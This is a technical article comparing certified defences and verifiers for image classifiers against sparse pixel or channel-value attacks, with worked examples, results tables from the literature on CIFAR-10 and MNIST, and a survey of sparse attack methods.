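Take 25 models and three classes, with 12 votes for cat, 7 for dog and 6 for frog. Plain voting certifies ⌊5/2⌋ = 2 features. In the second round, suppose five of the six frog models prefer cat to dog, so cat wins by 17 to 8. An attacker now has two ways to defeat cat:

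- **Win the second round.** Four switched votes leave cat ahead of dog by 13 to 12, so dog needs five. Frog could replace dog in the second round after one switch. But if six of the seven dog models prefer cat to frog, frog would trail by 18 to 7 and need six switches to win.
- **Keep cat out of the second round.** After four switches cat has 8 votes, and dog and frog share the other 17, so they cannot both have more than 8. Five switches can leave cat with 7 and the others with 9 each.

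Both routes take at least five altered features, so the radius rises from 2 to 4.

The paper gives two different stopping rules for a recursion that anyone implementing the run-off will need. The recursion uses the winner's leads over two rivals to compute how many features an attacker must change to keep the winner out. In the main text and the supplement's proof, it stops according to the larger lead, which gives the exact answer. The formula in the supplement's lemma uses the smaller lead, which is safe but can certify too few features. For leads of 2 and 5, it certifies one feature instead of two.

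### Which model receives each colour

The formula counts features, so the unit of the certificate depends on how the colours are divided among the models. If all three colours of a pixel go to the same model, repainting that pixel can change only one vote, and a radius of 4 means 4 pixels. If the colours go to three different models, repainting one pixel can change three votes, and a radius of 4 means 4 channel values, enough to repaint only one whole pixel.

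For CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd define a feature as one RGB pixel, which gives 1,024 features per image. Each model receives a three-channel image in which every pixel outside its group is zero. Their CIFAR-10 radii are therefore measured in pixels.

A small coding change could break this. Their rule assigns pixel number j to the model given by the remainder of j divided by T. Applied to a flattened list of 3,072 channel values, the same rule usually sends a pixel's three colour values to different models. With 115 models and the colour-by-colour order of the CIFAR-10 file, a pixel's green value would go 104 models past its red value in the cycle, and its blue value 93 past the red. The colours stay together only if T divides 1,024. If the list alternates red, green and blue, they never stay together. An implementation can be tested by changing all three colours of one pixel and checking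 that exactly one model receives a different input.

Separating the colours makes a pixel budget harder to certify. With plain voting, 115 models reach a median certified radius of 11 pixels, which requires a lead of 22 votes. With separated colours, the same radius would require a lead of 66 under the usual conversion from channel values.

Counting votes directly can certify more pixels than converting the channel certificate. Suppose nine groups of pixels each have a red, a green and a blue model, 27 in all. The nine blue models vote for dog and the other 18 vote for cat. Cat's lead of 9 votes certifies the ensemble against changes to 4 channel values, which converts to 1 pixel. But the blue models already vote for dog, so repainting a pixel can take only two votes from cat. Two repainted pixels still leave cat ahead by 14 to 13, so the ensemble is safe against changes to 2 pixels.

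The supplement has a general formula for features that feed several models. If a feature feeds φ models, altering it can reduce the winner's lead over a given rival by at most

φ + (winner's votes among those models) − (rival's votes among those models).

The certificate adds up the largest reductions until they exceed the predicted class's lead over a rival class, and repeats this for each rival. Setting φ to 3 gives a pixel certificate for separated colours.

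With 115 models, each could receive all three colour values at about 9 pixels or one colour value at about 27. Under a channel budget, one altered value changes at most one vote in either layout, so the better layout is the one whose models vote more accurately. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested only the layout with all three colour values.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The best median certified radii are 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST, both above ablation's best of 10. The table shows how the number of models affects the CIFAR-10 results with the run-off.

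| Models | Pixels per model (approx.) | Accuracy | Median certified radius (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 91.8% | 2 |
| 25 | 41 | 78.6% | 8 |
| 40 | 26 | 75.0% | 10 |
| 115 | 9 | 62.4% | 13 |
| 200 | 5 | 56.4% | 9 |
| 250 | 4 | 53.5% | 5 |

The 40-model ensemble matches the best ablation median while classifying 75.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 64.7% for ablation.

Much of the advantage comes from the run-off. With plain voting, the medians are 11 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, which is worse than ablation on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with the best setting of each method, plain voting certifies 35.6% of images against 26 altered pixels, compared with 35.8% for ablation and 38.4% for the run-off. Against 52 altered pixels, plain voting certifies more images than ablation (24.7% versus 21.2%), and the run-off certifies 27.6%.

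The choice of pixels for each model matters too. With 25 models, giving each model evenly spaced pixels certifies 25.0% of CIFAR-10 images against 12 altered pixels, compared with 14.2% for random groups. Square blocks did much worse than random groups, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and many blocks miss the centre of the picture. Even spacing fails for some numbers of models. With 32 models, for example, each would receive a single column of a 32-pixel-wide image.

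Certified accuracy at very large budgets should be compared with a simple baseline. A classifier that always returns the same label is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, and no attack can change its answer. An ensemble of 1,024 models, each given one pixel, certifies 12.6% of images against 130 altered pixels, only 2.6 percentage points more than the baseline.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 115 model runs and 7.3 milliseconds, which is about 740 times faster than ablation in the same tests. The 3,000-times speed-up in the paper's abstract comes from the weather table, and the speed-up on MNIST is 235 times. Training the 115 CIFAR-10 models took about 17 hours on one computer, while ablation took under two. Separate machines could train the models in parallel, at about nine minutes each.

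Part of the advantage over ablation on tabular data comes from being able to use decision trees, which do not suit ablation. On the weather data, the median certificate is 4 features with trees and 3 with linear models, compared with 1 for ablation with linear models.

### Protection against altered training data

Each model trains only on its own pixel positions, so altering one position in every training image affects only one model. The certificate therefore also covers changes to the training images. An ensemble of 180 models certifies 41.0% of CIFAR-10 test images against an attacker who may choose any 25 positions and change them in the test image and in all 50,000 training images (1.25 million training pixels).

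The positions must be the same in every image. An attacker who alters one pixel in each of 26 training images, at 26 different positions, exceeds the budget.

The guarantee also depends on how the models are trained:

- The training labels must be correct. All the models share them, so one false label could in principle change every vote. The supplement describes variants that divide the labels among the models as well.
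- Training must be deterministic, so that a model whose data did not change comes out the same.
- Random crops and flips must come after the program hides the other models' pixels. In the opposite order, shifting an image could move one altered pixel into several models' groups.

The method adapts an earlier defence that divides the training images instead of the pixels. Levine and Feizi, in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine malicious images inserted into the training set. That certificate does not cover changes to the test image.

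All these certificates assume that an attacker who reaches a model can make it vote for anything. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption for attacks that flip training labels and uses information from inside each model to certify more flips. With robust models, a few large partitions did better than many small ones.

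The same idea could help with pixels. In the vote of 15 for cat, 6 for dog and 4 for other labels, suppose a verifier proved that no change to a single pixel could switch a cat vote. An attacker would then have to alter at least two pixels for each cat vote switched, and the certified radius would rise from 4 pixels to 9.

### Distance to boxes

Box-NN, by Pal and colleagues, gives an image the label of the nearest box in a stored collection, without voting. Each box has a class label and a lower and upper limit for every input value. The distance from an image to a box is the number of the image's values that fall outside the box's limits, which is also the smallest number of values an attacker must change to move the image into the box.

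Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Each altered value can add at most one to d₁ and take at most one from d₂, so the prediction cannot change if the number of altered values r satisfies

r < (d₂ − d₁) / 2.

With distances of 12 and 39, the certified radius is 13. With distances of 12 and 38, the radius is only 12, because 13 changes could bring both distances to 25. Pal and colleagues prove their guarantee for r strictly less than half the margin between the distances, but their formula for certified accuracy also includes r equal to half the margin. Some of their radii may therefore be one too high, unless ties are resolved in favour of the original label.

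To learn the boxes, Pal and colleagues start with randomly chosen training images and extend each value by 0.1 in both directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then adjust the limits by gradient descent. During training, they measure how far each value lies outside its limits, because a count of the values outside their limits changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient.

Box-NN's design follows from a theorem about where images lie in the space of possible images. If some classifier withstands changes to ε of n values on at least a fraction 1 − δ of images, then at least one class has at least a fraction 1 − δ of its images in a region with volume at most C·exp(−ε²/n), where C is at least 1 and depends on the classifier. This bound is weak at practical budgets, so the case for Box-NN depends on its experiments. For 13 pixels of an MNIST digit, the exponential is 0.81, and the region could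 still fill most of the space.

### Results on greyscale images

Box-NN has a median certified radius of 13 pixels on MNIST, one more than feature partition aggregation with the run-off. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, its median is 22 pixels, compared with 16 for the 2019 version of ablation. Pal and colleagues did not compare it with improved ablation or feature partition aggregation on that dataset. The one-pixel lead on MNIST is small enough that the treatment of ties could affect the comparison.

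At small budgets, some settings of the older methods certify more MNIST images than Box-NN does. But Box-NN with a single set of boxes does better over a wide range of larger budgets than any one setting of the older methods.

Both datasets have one value per pixel, so these medians hold for either budget. Pal and colleagues report no results on colour images and say that boxes are hard to learn for more complicated datasets.

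### Boxes for colour images

A colour version of Box-NN would need a choice of unit. Let a(i, c) and b(i, c) be a box's limits for channel c of pixel i. The distance can count channel values or pixels:

- D_ch = the number of pairs (i, c) for which x(i, c) lies outside [a(i, c), b(i, c)];
- D_px = the number of pixels i for which at least one of the three values lies outside its limits.

D_px is the number of pixels that an attacker must repaint to enter the box. Every pixel with a colour outside its limits has to change, and repainting it can bring all three colours inside. One repainted pixel changes D_px by at most 1, so the original proof still holds and certifies r pixels when r < (d₂ − d₁)/2. The same repainting can change D_ch by as much as 3, so a classifier that uses D_ch certifies r pixels only when r < (d₂ − d₁)/6.

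The choice of distance can also change the predicted label. Suppose an image has two pixels outside the cat box, each in all three colours, and five pixels outside the dog box, each in one colour. The cat box is closer if we count pixels (two against five), but the dog box is closer if we count channels (five against six).

| Distance | To the cat box | To the dog box | Prediction | Certified radius |
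|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_px | 2 | 5 | cat | 1 pixel |
| D_ch | 6 | 5 | dog | 0 channel values |

Switching between the distances creates a different classifier, so both its accuracy and its certificates have to be measured again.

A classifier that uses D_px may also withstand many more channel changes than its pixel radius guarantees. The earlier distances of 12 and 39 certify 13 pixels. Suppose that every pixel outside a rival box is outside in at least two colours. An attacker must then change at least two channel values to bring one of those pixels inside, so each changed value reduces the margin of 27 by at most one on average. The prediction is therefore safe against changes to any 26 channel values, twice the 13 given by the standard conversion from pixels.

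## Verifying an ordinary network for either budget

A verifier works on an ordinary trained network, whereas ablation, random noise, partitioned models and Box-NN all need a specially built classifier. Only the step of the verifier's calculation that searches for the worst change differs between a pixel budget and a channel budget.

### A linear floor under the margin

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. If the margin over every rival stays above zero for every image within the budget, the label cannot change. A network's margin is too irregular to minimise directly, so the verifier computes a linear function g that never exceeds the margin on those images. If the lowest value of g is above zero, the lowest margin is too.

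Most of a network is already linear. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In many image networks, a function called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero. If a sum can't change sign, its ReLU is linear over the sum's range. If a sum can lie anywhere between −2 and 6, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines. The upper line rises from 0 at −2 to 6 at 6, which makes it 1.5 too high when the sum is 0. The lower line can be either zero or the sum itself. The verifier works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the result a valid lower bound on the margin. The final bound has one weight for each channel value of the image, plus a constant.

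Narrower ranges give tighter lines. If the sum could only lie between −1 and 3, the error at 0 would halve to 0.75. The verifier finds these ranges by applying the same method to each earlier neuron in turn. It therefore has to search for the worst allowed change at every neuron, counting changed pixels for a pixel budget and changed channels for a channel budget.

### The worst change under each budget

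Suppose channel values run from 0 to 1, and g gives the value x(i, c) a weight of w(i, c). The most that changing this one value can lower g is

- h(i, c) = −w(i, c) · x(i, c) if the weight is positive, because the worst new value is 0;
- h(i, c) = w(i, c) · (1 − x(i, c)) if the weight is negative, because the worst new value is 1.

A red value of 0.8 with a weight of 5, for example, has h = −4. These contributions are never positive, and they add up as they did for the linear classifier used to compare true radii. The lowest value of g is therefore

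- under a channel budget of m, g(x) plus the m lowest contributions h(i, c);
- under a pixel budget of k, g(x) plus the k lowest pixel totals H(i), where H(i) is the sum of h(i, c) over the pixel's three colours.

Take a starting margin of 5 and three pixels that matter:

| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue | Whole pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| B | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| C | −3 | −1 | 0 | −4 |

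With a channel budget of 1, the worst change is to the red channel of pixel A, which leaves 5 − 4 = 1, so the verifier certifies the image. With a pixel budget of 1, the worst change is to all of pixel B, which leaves 5 − 6 = −1, so the verifier cannot certify the image.

For a pixel budget, the program must add up the harm from each pixel's colour values before it ranks the pixels. Pixel B is the most harmful pixel, although the most harmful single value is in pixel A. A program that found the worst single value and repainted its pixel would choose A, compute a margin of 1 and issue a false certificate for a budget of one pixel.

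A result of −1 doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the true margin can be well above g. The image that minimizes g may still get the right label.

Small differences in the limits computed for early layers can decide whether a proof succeeds. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give an example with a budget of two changes and a tiny network with three single-channel inputs, each between −1 and 1. One neuron starts at 3.95, and the inputs can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. Counting only the two largest reductions gives a lower limit of −10.6, compared with −12 for all three. This and similar gains at the other neurons raise the lower limit on the network's output from −1 to 0.05, which is just enough for a proof.

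### The unit in auto_LiRPA

The open-source library auto_LiRPA computes linear bounds of this kind and has an option for l0 budgets. Deng and colleagues describe its l0 bound as entry-wise, whereas theirs is pixel-wise. For an RGB image stored as 3N numbers, a budget of 1 therefore allows a change to one channel value. In the example above, an entry-wise bound would leave a margin of 1, so a user who took the budget to mean pixels would believe the image was safe against any change to a single pixel.

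By the usual conversion, a certificate for 3k channel entries also covers k pixels, but this can be too conservative. Suppose the starting margin in the example were 7. Repainting the worst pixel would leave a margin of 1, enough to certify the network against one-pixel changes. The three worst channel changes would lower the margin by 4 in pixel A, 3 in pixel C and 2 in pixel B, leaving −2. The conversion would therefore give no certificate, even though repainting a single pixel cannot make all three changes.

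In the tests by Deng and colleagues, the library also reported some images as verified even though other programs had found successful attacks within the budget. The method is sound, but the code assumed that every input lies between 0 and 1, whatever limits the user supplied. Many networks take standardised inputs. With the usual scaling for MNIST, black is about −0.42 and white about 2.82, so the code left out most of the range of values open to an attacker. Supplying ordinary 0-to-1 images and making the scaling the network's first layer should avoid this.

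### The convex hull of the allowed images

Most fast verifiers accept only convex sets of images, which contain every blend of any two of their members. The images within a sparse budget do not form a convex set. Suppose the budget is one pixel, and one allowed image changes pixel A while another changes pixel B. Their average changes both pixels, so it exceeds the budget. The convex hull of the allowed images is the smallest convex set that contains them all.

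A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull. The rules for adding up the worst contributions are therefore exact for the hull too, and no tighter description of the allowed images could improve the minimum of a given g.

In November 2025, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out what this hull is. Their theorem measures how far each value has moved as a fraction δ of the distance from its original level to the legal limit on that side. A value that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 has covered 0.6 of the 0.8 available, so δ is 0.75. For images with one channel and a budget of t pixels, the convex hull is the set of all legal images with

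δ(1) + δ(2) + … + δ(N) ≤ t.

For images with several channels, each pixel contributes only its largest fraction. With a pixel budget of k, the hull is the set of all legal images with

max_c δ(1, c) + max_c δ(2, c) + … + max_c δ(N, c) ≤ k.

The maximum appears because an attacker who changes one colour of a pixel can change the others without using more of the pixel budget. A pixel with all three colours at their limits has fractions (1, 1, 1). It uses one unit of the pixel budget, which matches the maximum of 1. Adding the fractions would give 3 and wrongly exclude this image from a pixel budget of 1.

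One way to derive the condition is to give each pixel a switch, z(i), and let each of its three colour values move at most a fraction z(i) of the way to its limit. If every switch is either 0 or 1 and the switches add up to at most k, this is the pixel budget. Allowing fractional switches gives the convex hull of the images that budget permits. The smallest switch that permits a given change to a pixel equals the largest of the fractions its three colour values have moved, which is why the condition contains a maximum.

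Under a channel budget, every channel value has its own switch, so the 3N fractions must sum to at most m. This is the one-channel theorem applied to an image written as a list of 3N numbers.

The two hulls differ on an image halfway between one with all three channels of pixel B at their limits and one with only the red channel of pixel A at its limit. Its fractions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in B and (0.5, 0, 0) in A. The largest fractions in the two pixels add up to 1, so the image is in the hull for one pixel. All six fractions add up to 2, so it is outside the hull for one channel value.

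Without the restriction to legal images, the sum condition would let one value use the entire budget and move t times as far as its legal limit. The neuron that starts at 3.95 would then have a lower limit of −19.15, worse than the −12 from letting all three inputs change. For two changes, the theorem's volume formulas show that removing the restriction adds 60% to the volume with three inputs and only about 0.002% with twenty. But the added volume lies in long, thin corners, where a linear function reaches its minimum.

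### Why the bound fails on its own

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the linear bound alone with a budget of one pixel, on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. The CIFAR-10 network classified 70 of its images correctly, and an exact verifier had shown that 61 of those were robust to any one-pixel change. The linear bound verified none of the 61, and no images for either Fashion-MNIST network. On MNIST, it verified 94 of 97 robust images for a fully connected network. The four convolutional MNIST networks, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer, each had more than 90 robust images, and the bound verified between 0 and 57 per network.

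The verifier finds each neuron's range separately. The worst change for one neuron may be to a pixel in the top left corner, and the worst for its neighbour may be to a pixel in the bottom right. The ranges passed to the next layer allow for both changes at once, as if the attacker could choose a different pixel for every neuron. The lines used to bound each ReLU add further error.

Fixing in advance where the changes may occur removes much of this slack. The difficulty is the number of cases, since an MNIST image has about 15.6 billion sets of four pixels and 316 trillion sets of six.

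### Covering many pixel sets at once

A verifier can settle many cases together. If the label stays the same however all the pixels in a block of 50 change, it also stays the same for each of the 2,118,760 sets of five pixels inside that block. A covering design is a list of blocks that together contain every set of a given size. With seven pixels and a budget of two, there are 21 pairs, but seven blocks of three are enough:

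{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

Every pair appears in exactly one block. This design is called the Fano plane.

Calzone, a verifier that Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented at the SPLASH conference (2023), uses covering designs as follows:

1. Cover all sets of k pixels with large blocks.
2. For each block, let every pixel in it take any colour, and compute the linear bound.
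3. If the bound fails, cover that block with smaller blocks and try again.
4. If it fails on a block of only k pixels, pass the block to an exact solver, which either proves it safe or returns an image with a different label.

Verifying a larger block settles more cases at once but fails more often. Calzone tests random blocks of each size to estimate the success rate and running time, then picks the sequence of sizes with the lowest expected total time.

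Calzone's successor, CoVerD, allows blocks of different sizes and compares possible coverings by predicting their block sizes. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reports speed-ups of 2.8 and 5.1 times over Calzone, and proofs of robustness for some images at a budget of six pixels within 42 minutes.

Step 2 still lets all 50 pixels of a block change, although the attacker can change only five. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced it with the bound that adds up the effects of only the k worst pixels in the block. Larger blocks then pass the test, so there are fewer to check. On the largest budget tested for each network, this made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. For one convolutional MNIST network and a budget of five pixels, verification had exceeded the five-hour limit on three of the first ten images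 in every run. The new version proved all three robust in 72 to 148 minutes.

The same scheme would work for a channel budget, with blocks of channel values instead of pixels. CIFAR-10 images have 27 times as many sets of three channel values as sets of three pixels, but each block can also cover more of them. A block of 10 pixels and a block of 30 channel values both let 30 numbers vary, but the first contains 120 sets of three pixels and the second contains 4,060 sets of three channel values. Dividing the total number of sets by the number in each block gives a minimum of 1.49 million blocks for pixels and 1.19 million for channel values. Real coverings need more blocks than this, and these figures don't show which kind of block is easier to verify. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's colour tests, like those of Deng and colleagues, use only pixel budgets.

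### FocusBranch

FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues published in November 2026, can also divide the problem without fixing the position of every changed pixel. Each of its cases has a focus set of pixels and a level l. With a budget of k pixels, the case includes every image that has at most k − l changed pixels outside the focus set. Level 0 therefore covers the whole problem, while level k allows changes only inside the focus set, as in CoVerD.

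Suppose the budget is two pixels, the starting margin is 10, and four pixels can lower it by 6, 5, 2 and 1. Call them A, B, C and D. The worst two changes leave 10 − 11 = −1, so level 0 is inconclusive. FocusBranch can then make one case for each pixel, at level 1:

| Focus pixel | Worst allowed pair | Margin left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | −1 | inconclusive |
| B | A and B | −1 | inconclusive |
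| C | A and C | 2 | safe |
| D | A and D | 3 | safe |

Every pair that includes C or D is now safe, and only the pair A and B remains. The verifier recalculates all the neuron ranges for that pair, which usually tightens the bound, and calls the exact solver if the bound still fails. This method avoids more checks as the image size and the budget increase. For an MNIST image and a budget of five, proving one level-1 case safe rules out about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels.

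FocusBranch can also split a large focus set with a covering design. Before starting, it samples cases at every level and chooses the starting level and splitting plan with the shortest predicted time.

Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks, usually with 100 images each and a limit of 30 minutes per image. The table adds up their results. Candidates are correctly classified images with no known attack within the budget.

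| Pixel budget | Candidates | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by CoVerD with the improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 (99.8%) | 950 (99.6%) |
| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) | 782 (92.1%) |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) | 375 (50.7%) |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) | 131 (20.3%) |

The candidates exclude misclassified images and images on which an attack had already succeeded, so these percentages are not certified accuracies. Nearly all the images are greyscale, so most of the figures hold for either budget.

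Part of the advantage comes from processing many cases at once on the graphics cards. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison on one card without this parallel processing, mostly at budgets of five and six pixels. FocusBranch verified 432 images and CoVerD with the improved bound verified 352. FocusBranch led by 292 to 197 on fully connected networks but trailed by 140 to 155 on convolutional networks. Bounds for convolutional networks often depend on only a few pixels, so leaving even one change unrestricted lets the attacker reach the most harmful of those pixels. FocusBranch therefore nearly always starts at level k on these networks, and at that level its method is essentially the same as CoVerD's.

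### Three pixels and nine inputs on CIFAR-10

The only colour test of FocusBranch used a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, ten images and a budget of three pixels. Deng and colleagues found that the nine inputs in three colour pixels made the bounds loose and left much of the work to the exact solver. They took the known attacks from earlier work because σ-zero, the attack they used elsewhere, counts individual channel values rather than pixels.

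The network classified nine of the ten images correctly, and four of those already had a known attack. FocusBranch verified four of the remaining five, in an average of about five minutes, and ran out of time on the fifth. Without parallel processing, it verified none of them.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen had tested the same network and images with a five-hour limit, and their program proved all five images robust. For the image that FocusBranch could not prove robust, their program took about two hours and 36 minutes on eight graphics cards. Their improved bound helped less here than on most greyscale networks. Proving the five images robust took 41 to 225 minutes with the original CoVerD and 25 to 158 minutes with the new version.

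The five proofs give a certified accuracy of 50% at three pixels, and the known attacks show that this is also the true robust accuracy on these images. Ten images are too few to say much about the rest of the test set.

### The exact solver

The final solver uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each ReLU whose input range includes zero gets an on-off variable, which removes the error introduced by the enclosing lines. The switches from the convex-hull derivation can express the budget if each is restricted to exactly 0 or 1. A pixel budget uses one switch per pixel and allows at most k to be 1, while a channel budget uses one per channel value and allows at most m. A program can include both kinds of switch to check a joint budget.

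In principle the solver could do the verification alone. Deng and colleagues tried this with a pixel budget, and the solver verified 1,245 images on the fully connected networks, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch, and none on the convolutional networks. FocusBranch needed the solver for only 206 of its 2,799 successful proofs.

### What an exact answer adds

A randomised certificate gives only a lower bound on the radius, whereas an exact verifier that runs to completion can find the true value. If the verifier proves that no three-pixel attack succeeds but finds a four-pixel attack that does, the true radius is 3 pixels. On an RGB image, the true channel radius is then between 3 and 11.

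Exact answers can also determine the median radius for a set of images. One of the MNIST networks that Deng and colleagues tested has 512 neurons and was trained to resist sparse changes. FocusBranch verified 52 of 100 images at five pixels, and only 46 had no known attack at six, so the median radius on those images is exactly 5 pixels. The 2019 ablation classifier is more robust, with a median of at least 8 on the full MNIST test set, but that figure is only a lower bound.

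Verification avoids sampling error and leaves the network unchanged, so the network still classifies an image in one run and keeps its ordinary accuracy. However, networks small enough to verify may not be very accurate. The CIFAR-10 network is right on 70 of the first 100 test images, while the ablation classifier that keeps 75 pixels is right on 78.25% of the test set.

Network size is the main limit on verification. The largest network in the FocusBranch tests has 34,688 neurons and classifies MNIST digits. With a budget of three pixels and a time limit of one hour per image, FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates in an average of 13 minutes. Deng and colleagues put the practical range at thousands of neurons. The first layer of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 802,816 neurons, about 23 times as many as the entire MNIST network.

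## Testing a guarantee with an attack that uses the same count

Exact verifiers can handle only small networks. For a larger classifier, a tester can compare the certified radius with attack results, because every successful attack puts an upper limit on the true radius.

### Limits from both sides

Suppose a certificate covers 7 pixels for an image, and an attack changes the label by altering 12 pixels. The true radius is then between 7 and 11 pixels. If another attack succeeds with 9 pixels, only 7 and 8 remain possible. A success with 7 pixels or fewer would mean something is wrong, such as a bug in the certification code, an unlucky random sample or an attack that used illegal colours. Attacks therefore test the certification software as well as the classifier.

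The same ordering applies to a whole test set. At any budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack,

as long as the certificates are valid and all three figures refer to the same classifier, images and threat model.

If the first attack had altered 12 channel values instead of 12 pixels, those values could lie in as few as 4 pixels or as many as 12. If they lie in 12 pixels, the true radius is still between 7 and 11 pixels. If they lie in 4, the attack disproves the certificate. Subtracting 7 from 12 gives no meaningful gap here, because 7 is a number of pixels and 12 is a number of channel values.

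### What an attack in the other unit shows

Take a successful attack that changes m channel values in j pixels of an RGB image, so that j is between m/3 and m. The altered image fits a channel budget of m and also a pixel budget of j. It therefore limits both true radii:

r_ch ≤ m − 1 and r_px ≤ j − 1.

An attack that minimizes the number of changed channel values still gives a valid pixel limit, but that limit may be loose. The attack might stop at 6 values in 5 pixels when completely repainting 3 of those pixels would have been enough. A tester can check for a smaller set by letting every colour value in the 5 pixels change, searching again, and then restoring pixels one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. After a pixel attack, restoring individual colour values in the same way can lower the channel count.

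A failed attack is much weaker evidence for a guarantee when the two count changes in different units. The earlier toy classifier changes its label only when at least 3 pixels differ in all three colours, so every attack on 8 channel values fails, even though changing all three colours of 3 pixels works.

| Result on an RGB image | True radius in pixels | True radius in channel values |
|---|---|---|
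| An attack succeeds with 12 values in 5 pixels | at most 4 | at most 11 |
| A complete search of all changes to 12 channel values finds nothing | at least 4 | at least 12 |
| A complete search of all changes to 5 pixels finds nothing | at least 5 | at least 5 |
| An ordinary attack fails | no limit | no limit |

### The unit of each attack

| Attack | Unit | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA (2015) | channel values | changes the most promising pair of values at each step |
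| PGD₀ (2019) | pixels | follows the gradient, then undoes the changes outside the best k pixels |
| CornerSearch (2019) | pixels | tries extreme colours at every pixel, then combines promising ones |
| Sparse-RS (2020) | either | makes random swaps and keeps those that help |
| σ-zero (2024) | channel values | follows the gradient and removes small changes |
| Sparse-PGD (2024) | pixels | adjusts the colours and a separate on-off mask |
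| Sparse-AutoAttack (2024) | pixels | runs two versions of Sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS |
| Gradient-guided Random Search (2026) | pixels | makes swaps that the gradient suggests and keeps those that help |

Whether an attack counts pixels or channels often depends on a small detail of the code. For PGD₀, Croce and Hein add up a score over the three colours of each pixel before choosing which k pixels to keep. Ranking the colour values separately would turn it into a channel attack. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) use a mask with one entry per pixel, which switches all three colours on or off together. They call pixel sparsity "more meaningful than feature sparsity" and point out that earlier attacks use it too.

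You can't always tell from an attack's name whether it counts pixels or channel values, either. JSMA originally changed single values, but Croce and colleagues tested a version that picks a whole pixel and sets each of its colours to 0 or 1. Croce and Hein also reported JSMA's results in pixels, with a median of 47 needed on CIFAR-10, compared with 2 for CornerSearch. The difference in units can't be the main reason for this gap, because JSMA also did far worse on MNIST (46 pixels against 7), where each pixel has only one value.

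### Sparse-RS with both budgets

Sparse-RS starts by giving k random pixels random extreme colours, with each channel at 0 or 1. It then repeatedly swaps some of these pixels for others and keeps a swap only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. For a channel budget, Croce and colleagues run the same program but treat the image as a greyscale picture with three times as many pixels. They describe the two threat models as "not directly comparable".

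Their tests used both budgets on the same networks. They report errors under attack, which the table converts to accuracies.

| Network | Budget k | Accuracy, k pixels | Accuracy, k channel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 50 | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against changes of limited Euclidean length | 24 | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against changes of limited l1 size | 24 | 19.0% | 61.7% |

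The l1 size of a change is the sum of the amounts by which the channel values move. The network trained against such changes does only slightly better than the other CIFAR-10 network under the pixel budget, but far better under the channel budget. Croce and colleagues explain that the l1 size of an attack on 24 channel values is close to the size used in training.

The numbers fit this explanation. A value that moves to 0 or 1 at random moves by 0.5 on average, whatever its original value. The attack's random starting point has an average l1 size of 12 for 24 channel values, and 36 for 24 pixels. Zhong and Liu, who also test a network trained by this method, give its training limit as 12. A good result under the channel budget may therefore be weak evidence of robustness to changes in the same number of pixels.

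A network's true accuracy can't be higher under a pixel budget than under a channel budget of the same size, because the pixel budget allows every change the channel budget does. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, PGD₀ left 18.8% accuracy with 50 pixels, while an attack called PDPGD left 12.8% with 50 channel values. PGD₀ must therefore have missed successful attacks on at least 6% of the images.

### Matching units and strong attacks

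An attack can use the same unit as the guarantee and still be weak. Zhong and Liu tested CIFAR-10 networks against attacks with a budget of 20 pixels. The table gives each network's accuracy under each attack. For Sparse-PGD, it uses the better of the two versions for each network.

| Training | No attack | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
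| against changes of limited l1 size | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| against PGD₀ | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| against Sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

The network trained against PGD₀ looks robust when tested with PGD₀, but Sparse-AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 4.5%. The last network, trained with Sparse-PGD, shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. Its accuracy is 81.7% under Sparse-PGD but 61.8% under a random search that doesn't use the gradient.

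Sparse-AutoAttack runs each of its three attacks for up to 10,000 steps and passes only the images that are still correctly classified to the next attack. In the worst case, it needs about 70,000 forward passes per image, counting each gradient calculation as two.

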